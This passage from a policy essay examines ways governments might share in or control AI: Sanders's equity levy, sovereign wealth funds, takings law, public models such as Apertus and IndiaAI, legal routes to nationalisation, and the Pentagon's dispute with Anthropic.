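Nayebi applies this formula to a payment of 11% of GDP, roughly the size of a universal basic income. With public capture at about 15%, AI would have to make automated tasks 5.6 times as productive as they were before AI to fund the payment. At 33% capture, the requirement falls to 3.2 times. By the same formula, complete capture would lower it to about 1.5 times if costs did not rise. Going from 15% to 33% therefore lowers the requirement more than going from 33% to 100%, and Nayebi concludes that moderate capture achieves much of what full nationalisation could.

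Sanders's $350 billion is much smaller, at about 1.1% of GDP. Scaling the formula down to that amount gives a requirement of only about 1.2 times at the current level of capture. If the model is roughly right, ordinary taxes on AI income could soon pay for a $1,000 cheque. In that case, the cheque is a weak reason to take half of the companies, though much larger payments would be a better one.

Nayebi presents the model as a stress test rather than a forecast. Its "public capture" also differs from a public stake, because the model includes the income of every business that automates with AI, such as banks and factories, while Sanders's fund would own shares only in the companies that supply AI. If competition or free open-weight models forced those suppliers to cut their prices, their customers would keep most of the gain, and half of a supplier's shares might not be worth much. A public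 stake is worth most when a few developers keep large profits, which competition authorities usually try to prevent.

### Smaller stakes by agreement

OpenAI called for a public wealth fund in a policy paper earlier in 2026, before Sanders published his bill. The fund would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later met Sanders and told him that he supported public shareholdings but not a 50% stake. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting a 5% stake from each leading company. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that taxes on the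 relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for income support.

A 5% stake would pay each American very little. OpenAI has been seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would make a 5% stake worth $70 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $10. If all the companies behind Sanders's $7 trillion figure gave 5% of their shares, the yearly payment would be about $100.

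President Trump said in June that "pieces could be given to the American public". Munis cites reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured putting the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them to fund Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children.

The administration's main precedent is its deal with Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker for 9.9% of its shares, using grants and other support already awarded but not yet paid. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* notes that the stake came with no board seat and no governance or information rights. By April 2026 the stake was worth $36 billion, a paper gain of $27 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. Two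 officials who had run the government's chip subsidy programme under President Biden argued that the deal was unwise because Intel could raise money privately and turning its grants into shares would put it at a disadvantage to subsidised rivals. The gain doesn't refute them, since one good investment is little evidence that the policy is sound.

The government got a financial stake in Intel without control over the company. It got a golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some decisions but gives it no financial stake. Avi-Yonah thinks a golden share would suit AI companies better than Sanders's plan, because he values public ownership mainly as a way to regulate them.

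Bearer-Friend and Polcz distrust any voluntary deal. They expect the public to get non-voting shares that a later administration could give up, and they suspect that companies would offer the shares in exchange for lighter regulation. They are right that such a deal might not last, although Congress can repeal a tax too. Each deal deserves scrutiny for what the company gets in return for "free" shares, since neither side has an obvious reason to disclose it.

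### Alaska and Norway

Sanders often cites Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, then rose to $1,702 in 2024 and fell to $1,000 in 2025. Fortune (2026) gives $1,200 for 2026. If an AI dividend varied as much, families could not safely count on it to replace a wage.

Alaska and Norway also built their funds differently. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that they saved revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. They spread the money over many investments. Norway's fund may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any one company, and it invests only abroad. If oil or any single company does badly, the fund still has its other investments.

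Sanders's fund would hold half of each company in a single industry. To resemble Norway's fund, it would have to sell most of its AI shares and buy small stakes in companies across many industries. Its payments would then be steadier, but it would lose the control that Sanders wants.

### A tax or a taking?

The US Constitution lets Congress tax, but it requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. If courts treated the levy as a taking, the government would owe shareholders about what the shares were worth, and the plan would fail.

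Somin thinks it is plainly a taking. He argues that confiscating half of a business is like confiscating half of someone's house, and that calling it a tax changes nothing. He adds that taxes collect revenue, whereas Sanders openly wants control. Somin wrote before the bill's text appeared. Under that text, the Treasury would receive new shares, so the government could answer that no shareholder would have to hand over an existing one. This may not persuade a court, because each old share would still lose about half its value and half its voting power.

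Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that a tax need not be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to hand over. It treated the oyster case as different, partly because wild oysters had originally belonged to the state. Sanders's bill declares AI "a public resource", which might help if a court accepted it, but a declaration by Congress does not turn a company's model weights into public property.

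The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. The bill therefore describes the levy as an excise, a tax on an activity. A court might accept that description for companies engaged in AI business, or it might decide that the levy is a tax on owning them.

The raisin case makes the legal risk serious, and the size of the levy and the voting rights that come with the shares increase that risk. A lower tax that companies could pay in cash or non-voting shares would be much easier to defend. Somin concedes that voluntary deals like Trump's are less obviously unconstitutional, though he thinks they also have legal problems.

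### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owned half of an AI company would also buy its products, investigate it and decide whether its models were safe to release. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, DeHaven compares this to a referee having a stake in the teams.

If a new safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment would eventually fall by about $100 a person. Every American would have a small financial reason to oppose the rule, and politicians would know that. Norway has a similar conflict of interest outside its fund, because the state owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor and also sets climate policy.

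Supporters can fairly reply that governments already lose tax revenue when strict rules reduce profits, yet still regulate banks and drug companies. The bill also requires the fund's directors to put safety and workers ahead of profit when the two conflict. Avi-Yonah describes a political pressure in the opposite direction, because voters might blame a government for harm done by a company it partly owned.

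But Reason (2026) objects that a company whose directors vote against its financial interests is unlikely to stay profitable. That overstates the problem, since companies often survive costly rules, but the bill's aims do conflict. The commission could save a million jobs by stopping a company from automating them, but the cheque would then shrink. Separating the right to vote from the right to the money would make this conflict easier to manage: a fund could hold non-voting shares while a separate regulator dealt with safety. Some people who share Sanders's worries about tech billionaires also reject his plan, as in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*.

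### The position in December 2026

Trump has talked about taking government stakes in AI companies but has not announced one. Asked in a TIME interview about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 1 December Semafor reported that he had privately raised the idea of a stake in Nvidia, but not with the company. The government could not acquire that stake the way it did Intel's, because it has no comparable grants to convert into shares. Trump had said in November that he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal issues such as insider trading. He personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, which the White House says outside institutions manage independently.

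By then the government had stakes in 41 companies, by the Cato Institute's count, and had acquired them without congressional approval. Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms, and DeHaven expects them to investigate these holdings in 2027.

S. 4825 still has little chance of becoming law. It had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and it will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders could introduce it again, but if Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists safety standards, independent evaluations and incident reporting among the leading proposals for the next Congress, and does not mention public shareholdings. Sanders has since proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. A small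 non-voting stake, which the White House could negotiate with one company at a time, looks much more likely than his fund.

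## The case for AI systems built and run by the state

A state can gain some influence over AI without owning any part of an AI company. It can build computing centres, collect data or train models, and offer them alongside what private companies sell, as a public library operates alongside bookshops. Policy scholars call this a public option. It leaves existing companies in private hands and takes nobody's property, so it avoids the constitutional problems of Sanders's fund. But the state has to pay for it, and people have to want to use what it builds.

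### Why build at all

The cut-off ordered in June 2026 made independence from foreign suppliers the most pressing reason for states to build and run their own AI systems. A government that runs a model on its own machines can keep using it after such an order, and can process tax or immigration files without sending them to a foreign company.

Supporters also want the people who build powerful systems to answer to the public. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alex Pascal argued that if a model develops dangerous abilities, public employees should be the first to encounter them, because corporate executives have mainly economic incentives. Public projects can also serve people whom companies neglect as unprofitable, such as speakers of minor languages.

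A public system would also give governments a benchmark for private suppliers. An agency that runs its own model knows roughly what that costs and how well the model works, so suppliers would find it harder to overcharge the agency. If customers can switch to the public service, private suppliers may have to cut their prices or improve. The benchmark depends on the public price reflecting real costs, since a heavily subsidised price is a poor guide to what a company should charge.

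### Four routes to public AI

*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares nine governments' programmes and identifies four routes to public AI. A country may take one route for chips and computing centres and another for models or applications.

| Route | What the state does | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Buys or subsidises computing and tools from private firms | IndiaAI; a US pilot that gives researchers computing donated by companies | The state depends on its suppliers and may entrench the largest |
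| Networked collaboration | Funds universities and research institutes, which make the technical decisions | Canada's AI institutes; New York's Empire AI | Rivalling companies takes great scale and coordination |
| State-corporate fusion | Invests in and steers companies close to the government | China; the United Arab Emirates | Outsiders can't easily tell public benefit from private gain |
| Public options | Builds and runs the service itself | Japan's ABCI computing service | The state must keep spending and keep skilled staff |

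Sitaraman and Parek count all four as public AI, even though private firms build and own most of an outsourced system. Outsourcing is usually quickest, but officials who never build anything may lose the ability to judge what they are buying.

Sitaraman and Parek also expect outsourcing and state-corporate fusion to deepen inequality, because private investors receive the returns. That isn't inevitable, since a government can ask for shares in exchange for its help. India may do so by taking a 1–2% stake in Sarvam AI, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

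Every way of building a state-run AI system requires someone to buy chips. The designers of Dawn, a British public supercomputer in Cambridge, worried that Nvidia's proprietary software would tie them to Nvidia's hardware, so they chose chips from Intel, another American company.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released a language model called Apertus in September 2025. Universities designed it, as in a networked collaboration, and it also works as a public option because anyone can download it for free.

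In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe two versions of the model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words) from 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the data was not in English. They used only openly available text and left out websites whose owners had told AI crawlers to stay away. If a website refused crawlers in January 2025, they also removed copies made years earlier.

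The team also left some tokens out of the calculation the model learns from, to stop it reproducing passages word for word. In its tests, this worked even for passages the model had been trained on 128 times. The team published the weights, the code and the scripts for rebuilding the training data, so outsiders can check what went into the model.

The main training run for the larger model took about 6 million GPU hours. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing.) It used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 GPUs in Alps, CSCS's supercomputer. The run needed 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, about two-thirds of the threshold for a large model in Sanders's bill. Indian suppliers have bid to provide a similar Nvidia chip for about ₹140, or $1.55, an hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). At that price the run would have cost around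 $9 million, not counting salaries, failed attempts or earlier experiments.

Apertus did well against other fully open models on multilingual tests. But Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that the original 70-billion-parameter version remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. A manager at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, estimated that it was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Part of that gap exists because the team's own rules excluded some data, which left less to train on.

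Version 1.5 followed in July 2026, after the team trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the larger model can now interpret images, reason before it answers and take in four times as much text at once. By September, Apertus had passed four million downloads, though downloads are weak evidence of use. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments.

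One of these is in the canton of Ticino, which uses the smaller model to translate administrative documents, including sensitive files from its migration office. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus in a service that answers citizens' questions. It found version 1.5 better than the original, but still worse than commercial models at giving only answers that the sources support. Liip has not used it for any client. The developers plan a second version for 2027.

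### The IndiaAI Mission

India has concentrated on giving people access to computing. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years, or about $1.1 billion (a crore is ten million). The Financial Express article *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* lists ₹4,563 crore for computing, ₹1,971 crore for models and ₹1,943 crore for start-up finance. Most of the rest is for training people and developing applications.

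Private companies, including parts of the Reliance and Tata groups, own most of the chips in the IndiaAI Mission. They bid to supply GPUs, and the state subsidises the users' bills. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the state covers the full cost for teams building foundation models, large models that others can adapt, and 40% for other work. By December 2025, users could rent a GPU for ₹65, or about 72 cents, an hour. The original target was 10,000 GPUs, according to the government's Press Information Bureau, but the programme had 38,000 by December 2025 and more than 45,000 by June 2026. The government has also ordered its own computer for a data centre in Delhi, capable of about 1.1 billion billion operations a second.

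By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals for models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The developers keep the intellectual property. Sarvam AI has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and later in the year another start-up produced EKA-1, which has 26 billion. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported a further launch on 26 November. According to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*, some of the programme's models outperform frontier models on regional tests, particularly at understanding documents. That is plausible for material in Indian languages, but it doesn't show that the programme's models are close to frontier models in general ability.

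India has found it easier to supply computing than to get people to use it. In October a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Financial Express cites an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group which found that nearly 80% of the programme's GPUs sit unused. Most Indian companies run their AI on foreign cloud services, and few start-ups train models. By August the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, with a total of 9.3 million GPU hours, which 38,000 GPUs could supply in about ten days. (That total may leave out the teams building foundation models.)

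The government has agreed to let suppliers sell computing abroad until Indian demand picks up. In its latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, it also plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and pass it on to users as they apply. This shifts the risk of idle chips from the companies to taxpayers. Buying every hour at the earlier average bid of about ₹115 an hour would cost around ₹5,000 crore, more than the programme's whole computing budget. The government presumably intends to buy fewer hours or cheaper chips.

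Overall spending has been far below plan. The mission spent ₹19 crore in its first financial year. The government cut its second-year budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and then allotted ₹1,000 crore for the third. Even if the mission spends both budgets in full, it will have used less than 18% of its five-year budget in three years.

India's prices also make a poor benchmark. Officials told Business Standard that suppliers would have to charge more abroad because the government subsidises the Indian price, although Sitaraman and Parek thought the suppliers' other customers might demand the same low rates. And choosing the lowest bidder encourages suppliers to offer older chips.

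### What a public system can do at this scale

Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to invest $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, or roughly IndiaAI's planned five-year budget every two days. Anthropic pays slightly more than that budget each month to lease the Colossus data centres. Alphabet's figure includes its other businesses, but excluding them could not plausibly close the gap.

A public system on a small budget can still translate, summarise and search documents, including in languages that companies neglect and on machines the government controls. It can also give researchers a model whose training data they can examine. AI Singapore, a national programme, adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages partly for that reason. Building a public system also keeps together a group of people who know how to train a large model, and a country could not assemble such a group quickly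 in an emergency.

Apertus cannot replace Claude Mythos. It is weak at programming, so a European bank without access to Mythos could not use it to find the software flaws that Mythos can find. A public model also cannot serve as a price benchmark for abilities it lacks. It can help a ministry judge a fair price for translation, but not for an AI system that carries out long programming projects.

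A government could also skip training and run the best available open-weight model on public computers. For many tasks this would give better results than Apertus at a lower cost, and nobody could withdraw the model. The remaining reasons to train a national model are its known training data, the languages it covers, the skills its developers gain, and insurance in case foreign companies stop publishing weights. These are good reasons for a project as cheap as Apertus, but they would not justify spending many billions to try to match the most advanced models.

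### Can a government hire the people?

A 2024 paper by Sitaraman and Pascal called for the US government to build its own AI, from data centres up to applications. In response, Glenn Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business and previously worked in government supercomputing, argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that even a much larger budget would not be enough.

Lockwood says the government would have to pay its AI staff more than the president earns to compete with private laboratories. He doubts that money alone would keep them, because agencies move slowly by consensus and do little about weak performers, which demoralises ambitious people. If Congress failed to pass a budget, a data centre full of expensive chips might stand idle. Lockwood calls competing with the largest AI companies "not tractable, full stop". He would rather the government worked with industry,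 as the US Department of Energy already does when it hires contractors to run national laboratories and build their supercomputers.

He is persuasive about the frontier, where the difference in spending would probably settle the matter even if salaries were equal. Unsteady funding is also a problem. Britain cut money for public computing after its 2024 election, and India has halved the annual allocation for its AI mission.

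Lockwood also doubted that public computing centres could manage long training runs. He wanted to see one of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, at a government laboratory, train a trillion-parameter model all the way through. Apertus partly meets his standard. Alps ranks in the top ten, and its engineers completed a full run, although their model had less than a tenth as many parameters as he asked for. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that driver faults, an operating-system bug and slow storage disrupted early runs, and that the engineers had to plan for a failure every few hours. The engineers fixed enough of these problems that 4,096 GPUs eventually worked at about 80% of ideal efficiency.

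The Swiss project also suggests a partial solution to the pay problem. Most of the people who built Apertus work at universities, where researchers may accept lower pay for the freedom to publish and access to a large computer. They could still leave for private laboratories later. India's government funds start-ups instead of hiring such people itself, but it then learns less about building models.

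Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, wants to provide trustworthy, transparent AI that organisations can build on. When version 1.5 came out, he said that it was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026). Ticino's translation service suggests that a public model can be useful without being at the frontier.

But this reply supports only some of the reasons for public AI. A model two years behind is good enough for confidential translation, but not for protecting a country's banks from the newest hacking tools. Public employees will be the first to encounter dangerous abilities only if they work on the most advanced models. If Lockwood is right that a government cannot develop such models by building its own laboratory, the argument about dangerous abilities favours taking control of a company that already develops them.

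## The case for taking over AI companies

A government that cannot build a leading AI laboratory could take over a company that already runs one. Under full nationalisation, the state acquires the company and the power to run it. No American government has done this to an AI company, but people in the industry discuss it openly. Early in 2026 Alex Karp, head of the military software company Palantir, warned that companies which threatened office jobs and snubbed the military would bring nationalisation on themselves. Wilkins also reports, in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, that Sam Altman thought it might be better for the government to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), although he considered this unlikely on the current path. By June, Karp claimed he had spent six months telling other technology chiefs that the government would nationalise their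 companies, according to Fortune (2026).

### Security, rescue and confiscation

In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that national security concerns would lead to a US government AI project by about 2027 or 2028. He argued that companies might build superintelligence by about 2030 and that the first country to have it could gain an overwhelming military advantage. He thought a start-up could not stop Chinese spies from stealing its model weights, and that the US government would not let a chief executive control such a weapon.

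Aschenbrenner thought AI developers and cloud providers might join a government venture more or less voluntarily, so the government would not have to buy them. They would work for it much as Lockheed Martin works for the Pentagon, while the leading researchers moved to a secure site. The project would use its systems for defence before civilian purposes. If investors kept their shares, this would be a very thorough form of soft nationalisation. The US government has since started vetting customers and restricting releases, but it has not merged any laboratories, so his main prediction is still open.

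The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue for government intervention on different grounds in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They say frontier models cost a great deal to train, lose their value within months and compete with free models that are only slightly worse. In their view, the two companies will collapse if investors decide that neither will ever earn a steady profit, even though many people find their products useful.

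Under the proposal, the government would in that case divide each company in two. The researchers and product developers would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. The new agencies would take no advertising, train only on properly licensed data and limit training runs according to their costs and benefits. They would try to make AI useful to people and stop pursuing AGI.

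This argument partly undermines itself, because if other developers give away models that are nearly as good, the public would lose less from a collapse than Schneier and Sanders suggest. Another company might also buy the failed laboratories. Their case for keeping the research teams together is stronger, since a downloaded model cannot replace the people who would have built the next one. For now, investors show little sign of rejecting the companies. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn.

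National security journalist Spencer Ackerman would nationalise AI companies whether or not they failed. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman describes the bill as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not excuse a company from liability for smaller harms. Hubinger's estimate better supports Ackerman's view that private owners should not be making these decisions.

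Many people took the column for a call to bail out the companies. Three days later, Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners "should get nothing". He wants to expropriate the industry, which he thinks is embedding itself in the security state. He calls this a question of sovereignty and says the people must win. Taking power from the companies still leaves open which public body would run the models and whether it would train stronger ones.

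The three proposals would lead to very different institutions. Aschenbrenner's project would work in secret and try to build more powerful systems as fast as possible, while Schneier and Sanders want agencies that work openly and have stopped competing to build such systems. But Congress might pass much the same law to permit either approach, and a later president could use that law for the plan its sponsors opposed.

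### How a takeover would work in law

The government could buy shares from willing sellers, using money that Congress had approved. But even if it bought every ordinary share in OpenAI and Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint OpenAI's whole board and Anthropic's trust would still elect most of Anthropic's. The government would also need the special shares that carry these powers, and their holders could refuse to sell.

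**Eminent domain** lets the government take private property for public use without the owner's consent. Officials can use it only where Congress has authorised them to, and they must pay just compensation. Courts usually set this at the market price, ignoring any change caused by the planned takeover. Compensation can cover more than a business's equipment. In 1942 the US Army took over a laundry in Omaha for the rest of the Second World War, and the Supreme Court later ruled that the government also had to pay for the customers the owners lost.

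Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would almost certainly fail in court. The Volokh Conspiracy cites two property law scholars, Richard Epstein and Eduardo Peñalver, who disagree about most things but agree that the government must pay when it confiscates property outright. The Supreme Court found a taking even when a New York landlord had to give up a small part of a roof for a cable box.

The government might instead take a copy of the weights and leave the company alone. The Supreme Court has recognised trade secrets as property since 1984, so the company could probably claim compensation. But courts measure compensation by what the owner loses rather than what the government gains. If the copy stayed in a military data centre, the company would keep its model and customers and might lose little. It could lose an enormous amount if an agency offered the model to the public for free.

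Ackerman proposes using the **Defense Production Act** of 1950. It lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before those of other customers. It also lets the president direct scarce materials and facilities to national defence. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. The original act also let the president requisition property, but that part expired in 1953, so today's version cannot transfer ownership of a company. The act could probably give the Pentagon priority over other customers for a developer's computing power. It is much less certain whether it could force the developer to retrain a model to do something the company has never sold.

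A president who acted without Congress would also have to deal with **the Youngstown ruling**. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He argued that a shortage of steel would endanger American troops. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither the Constitution nor any law gave him the power to seize the mills. Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action goes against the will of Congress. Truman gave the mills back, and the workers went on strike.

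Truman had legal ways to seize property, but his government considered them too slow. One of them, the Selective Service Act of 1948, still allows the president to take possession of a plant if its owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces, and requires fair compensation. Congress wrote this law for factories that make goods, so a court might not extend it to a company that trains AI models.

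The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 shows how much control Congress can take over a technology. It gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material in the country and nearly every plant that could produce it. The act barred patents on making the material and on using it in weapons, and made most information about the material secret from the moment that information was created. The government had to pay just compensation for the property and patents it took. Congress began to loosen this monopoly in 1954.

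Congress could pass a similar law for AI that made the state the owner of every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. But the government had little to buy in 1946 because it had paid for almost the entire nuclear industry during the war, whereas private investors paid for the frontier AI companies. Uranium is also scarce and hard to process, while anyone with a copy of a model can make more, so legal ownership would give the state a monopoly only if no copies left its control.

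### Could the government take a model as a punishment?

The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, might offer a way to take AI assets without paying. Its ban would include any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would also pause work on models trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, developers would need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

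Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports in one sentence that companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets associated with violations, but it does not quote the clause. When Sanders first announced the plan, his office spoke of a "corporate death penalty" but did not say whether a company would have to liquidate its assets, according to The Daily Wire. The forfeiture clause is therefore unconfirmed, and its exact reach is uncertain.

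If the clause works as Tom's Guide describes, the government could take a company's assets only as punishment for a violation, which is not nationalisation in the usual sense. The government does not owe compensation for property it lawfully takes as a punishment, although the Constitution forbids excessive fines, and a court might consider the loss of a trillion-dollar company excessive. The government would then own a system that the same law forbids anyone to deploy. The new department could also order companies to disable dangerous systems, so a seized superintelligence would probably be switched off.

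The bill has little chance of passing soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to get through the Republican-controlled Congress. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that both versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee after the November midterms.

| Legal route | What the government would get | What it would pay | What it needs from Congress |
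|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary purchase | The rights attached to the shares it buys | The price the sellers accept | Money |
| Eminent domain | The property that Congress names | Market value | Authority and money |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for its orders, but no ownership | The price of what it orders | Nothing new while the act is in force |
| Selective Service Act | Possession of a plant that refuses a military order | Fair compensation | Nothing new, if the act covers AI companies |
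| A monopoly like that of 1946 | All models above a set threshold | Compensation for existing property | A new law and money |
| Forfeiture | Assets tied to a violation | Nothing | A new law |

### What it would cost

OpenAI's target valuation of $1.4 trillion is a starting price. Anthropic's price is less certain, but $1 trillion is a reasonable round number, since Schneier and Sanders mention talk of trillion-dollar valuations when both companies filed to sell shares in June. Together, the two would cost about $2.4 trillion, or roughly $7,000 for every American. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, a court would normally start from the market price, and a 10% change in that price would change the total by about $100 billion.

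Buying the two companies would cost about a third of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spends each year, and 12 times the yearly federal research budget, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion. Borrowing the money at 4.5% would cost about $108 billion a year in interest. Taxpayers would lose much less than the purchase price if the companies kept earning money under public ownership. But Schneier and Sanders want the new agencies to stop maximising profit, and Aschenbrenner's project would put defence ahead of commercial customers. Either plan would reduce the income available to repay the debt.

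Buying two companies would not give the state control of the whole industry. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so the government would have to separate it from Alphabet or buy Alphabet's many unrelated businesses too. Bernie Sanders's estimate for his proposed fund implies that the companies covered by his share levy are worth $14 trillion in total, about two years of federal spending.

The government might save money by taking only the special shares that elect each company's board, though the market value of those votes is hard to estimate. If it paid little for them and then ran the company at a loss, the other shareholders would bring claims arguing that it had in effect taken their investment too.

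### When a takeover becomes a bailout

A takeover is a bailout to the extent that it spares investors and lenders losses they would otherwise bear. Paying anything close to $1.4 trillion for OpenAI after a collapse would be a bailout, but paying that price while the company was healthy would not, because its owners could have sold their shares to someone else.

Bankruptcy could give Schneier and Sanders much of what they want at a far lower price. In an American bankruptcy, lenders are paid before shareholders, who often receive nothing. The government could bid for the weights and hire the staff. The bankrupt company could also get out of long contracts, such as Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.25 billion a month for the Colossus data centres, although their owner could claim damages in the bankruptcy.

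This is broadly how the US government came to own most of General Motors in 2009. The old shareholders lost their investment, and the company went through bankruptcy with about $50 billion of public money. The government sold its last shares in 2013, at an overall loss of about $11 billion. In September 2008, the government had also taken almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for rescuing it. A former shareholder sued, and in 2015 a judge found the terms unlawful but awarded no money, because AIG's shares would have been worthless without the rescue. An appeals court later threw out the claim. Ackerman's proposal that owners should get nothing is therefore much easier to carry out when the company has already failed.

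Schneier and Sanders reject a "golden parachute" for executives and investors, and they would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service. Taxpayers would still have to pay the companies' running costs, which the companies are assumed to be unable to pay themselves. The lease on Colossus alone would cost $15 billion a year at the current price. Such spending might be worthwhile for a useful public service.

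### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A state has less need to own an AI company if it can get what it wants in other ways. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested this in early 2026 by demanding that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Claude was already being used in classified government systems, but Anthropic barred the military from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or to run fully autonomous weapons, and would not drop either restriction.

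In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to agree. He threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply the model on his terms or to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused and pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger.

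Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act. Instead, on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law.

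Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and the government did not take over the company. The government still needed Anthropic's models after the dispute, and by June the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos.

The Cairo Review describes this dispute as a fight over who decides how the state may use a model. A private developer wants its own limits to apply, while a military customer wants to be limited only by the law. If the military comes to depend on a model, officials are likely to insist on this more firmly. But the court cases suggest that an American company can resist, at least for a while, if it can survive without the government's business.

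Soft nationalisation can also involve companies other than the developer. Public reports suggest that Amazon's cloud business, which hosted Fable 5, alerted officials in June to the way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review expects cloud providers to become something like regulators, because a few of them supply the computing power that AI developers need. It says the frontier companies may come to resemble defence contractors, with private shareholders, security clearances and priority for the government in a crisis. Governments can also gain influence through shareholdings and vetoes. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) groups these with "backdoor nationalization", citing Intel and U.S. Steel, and objects to them whether the government's justification is security or democracy.

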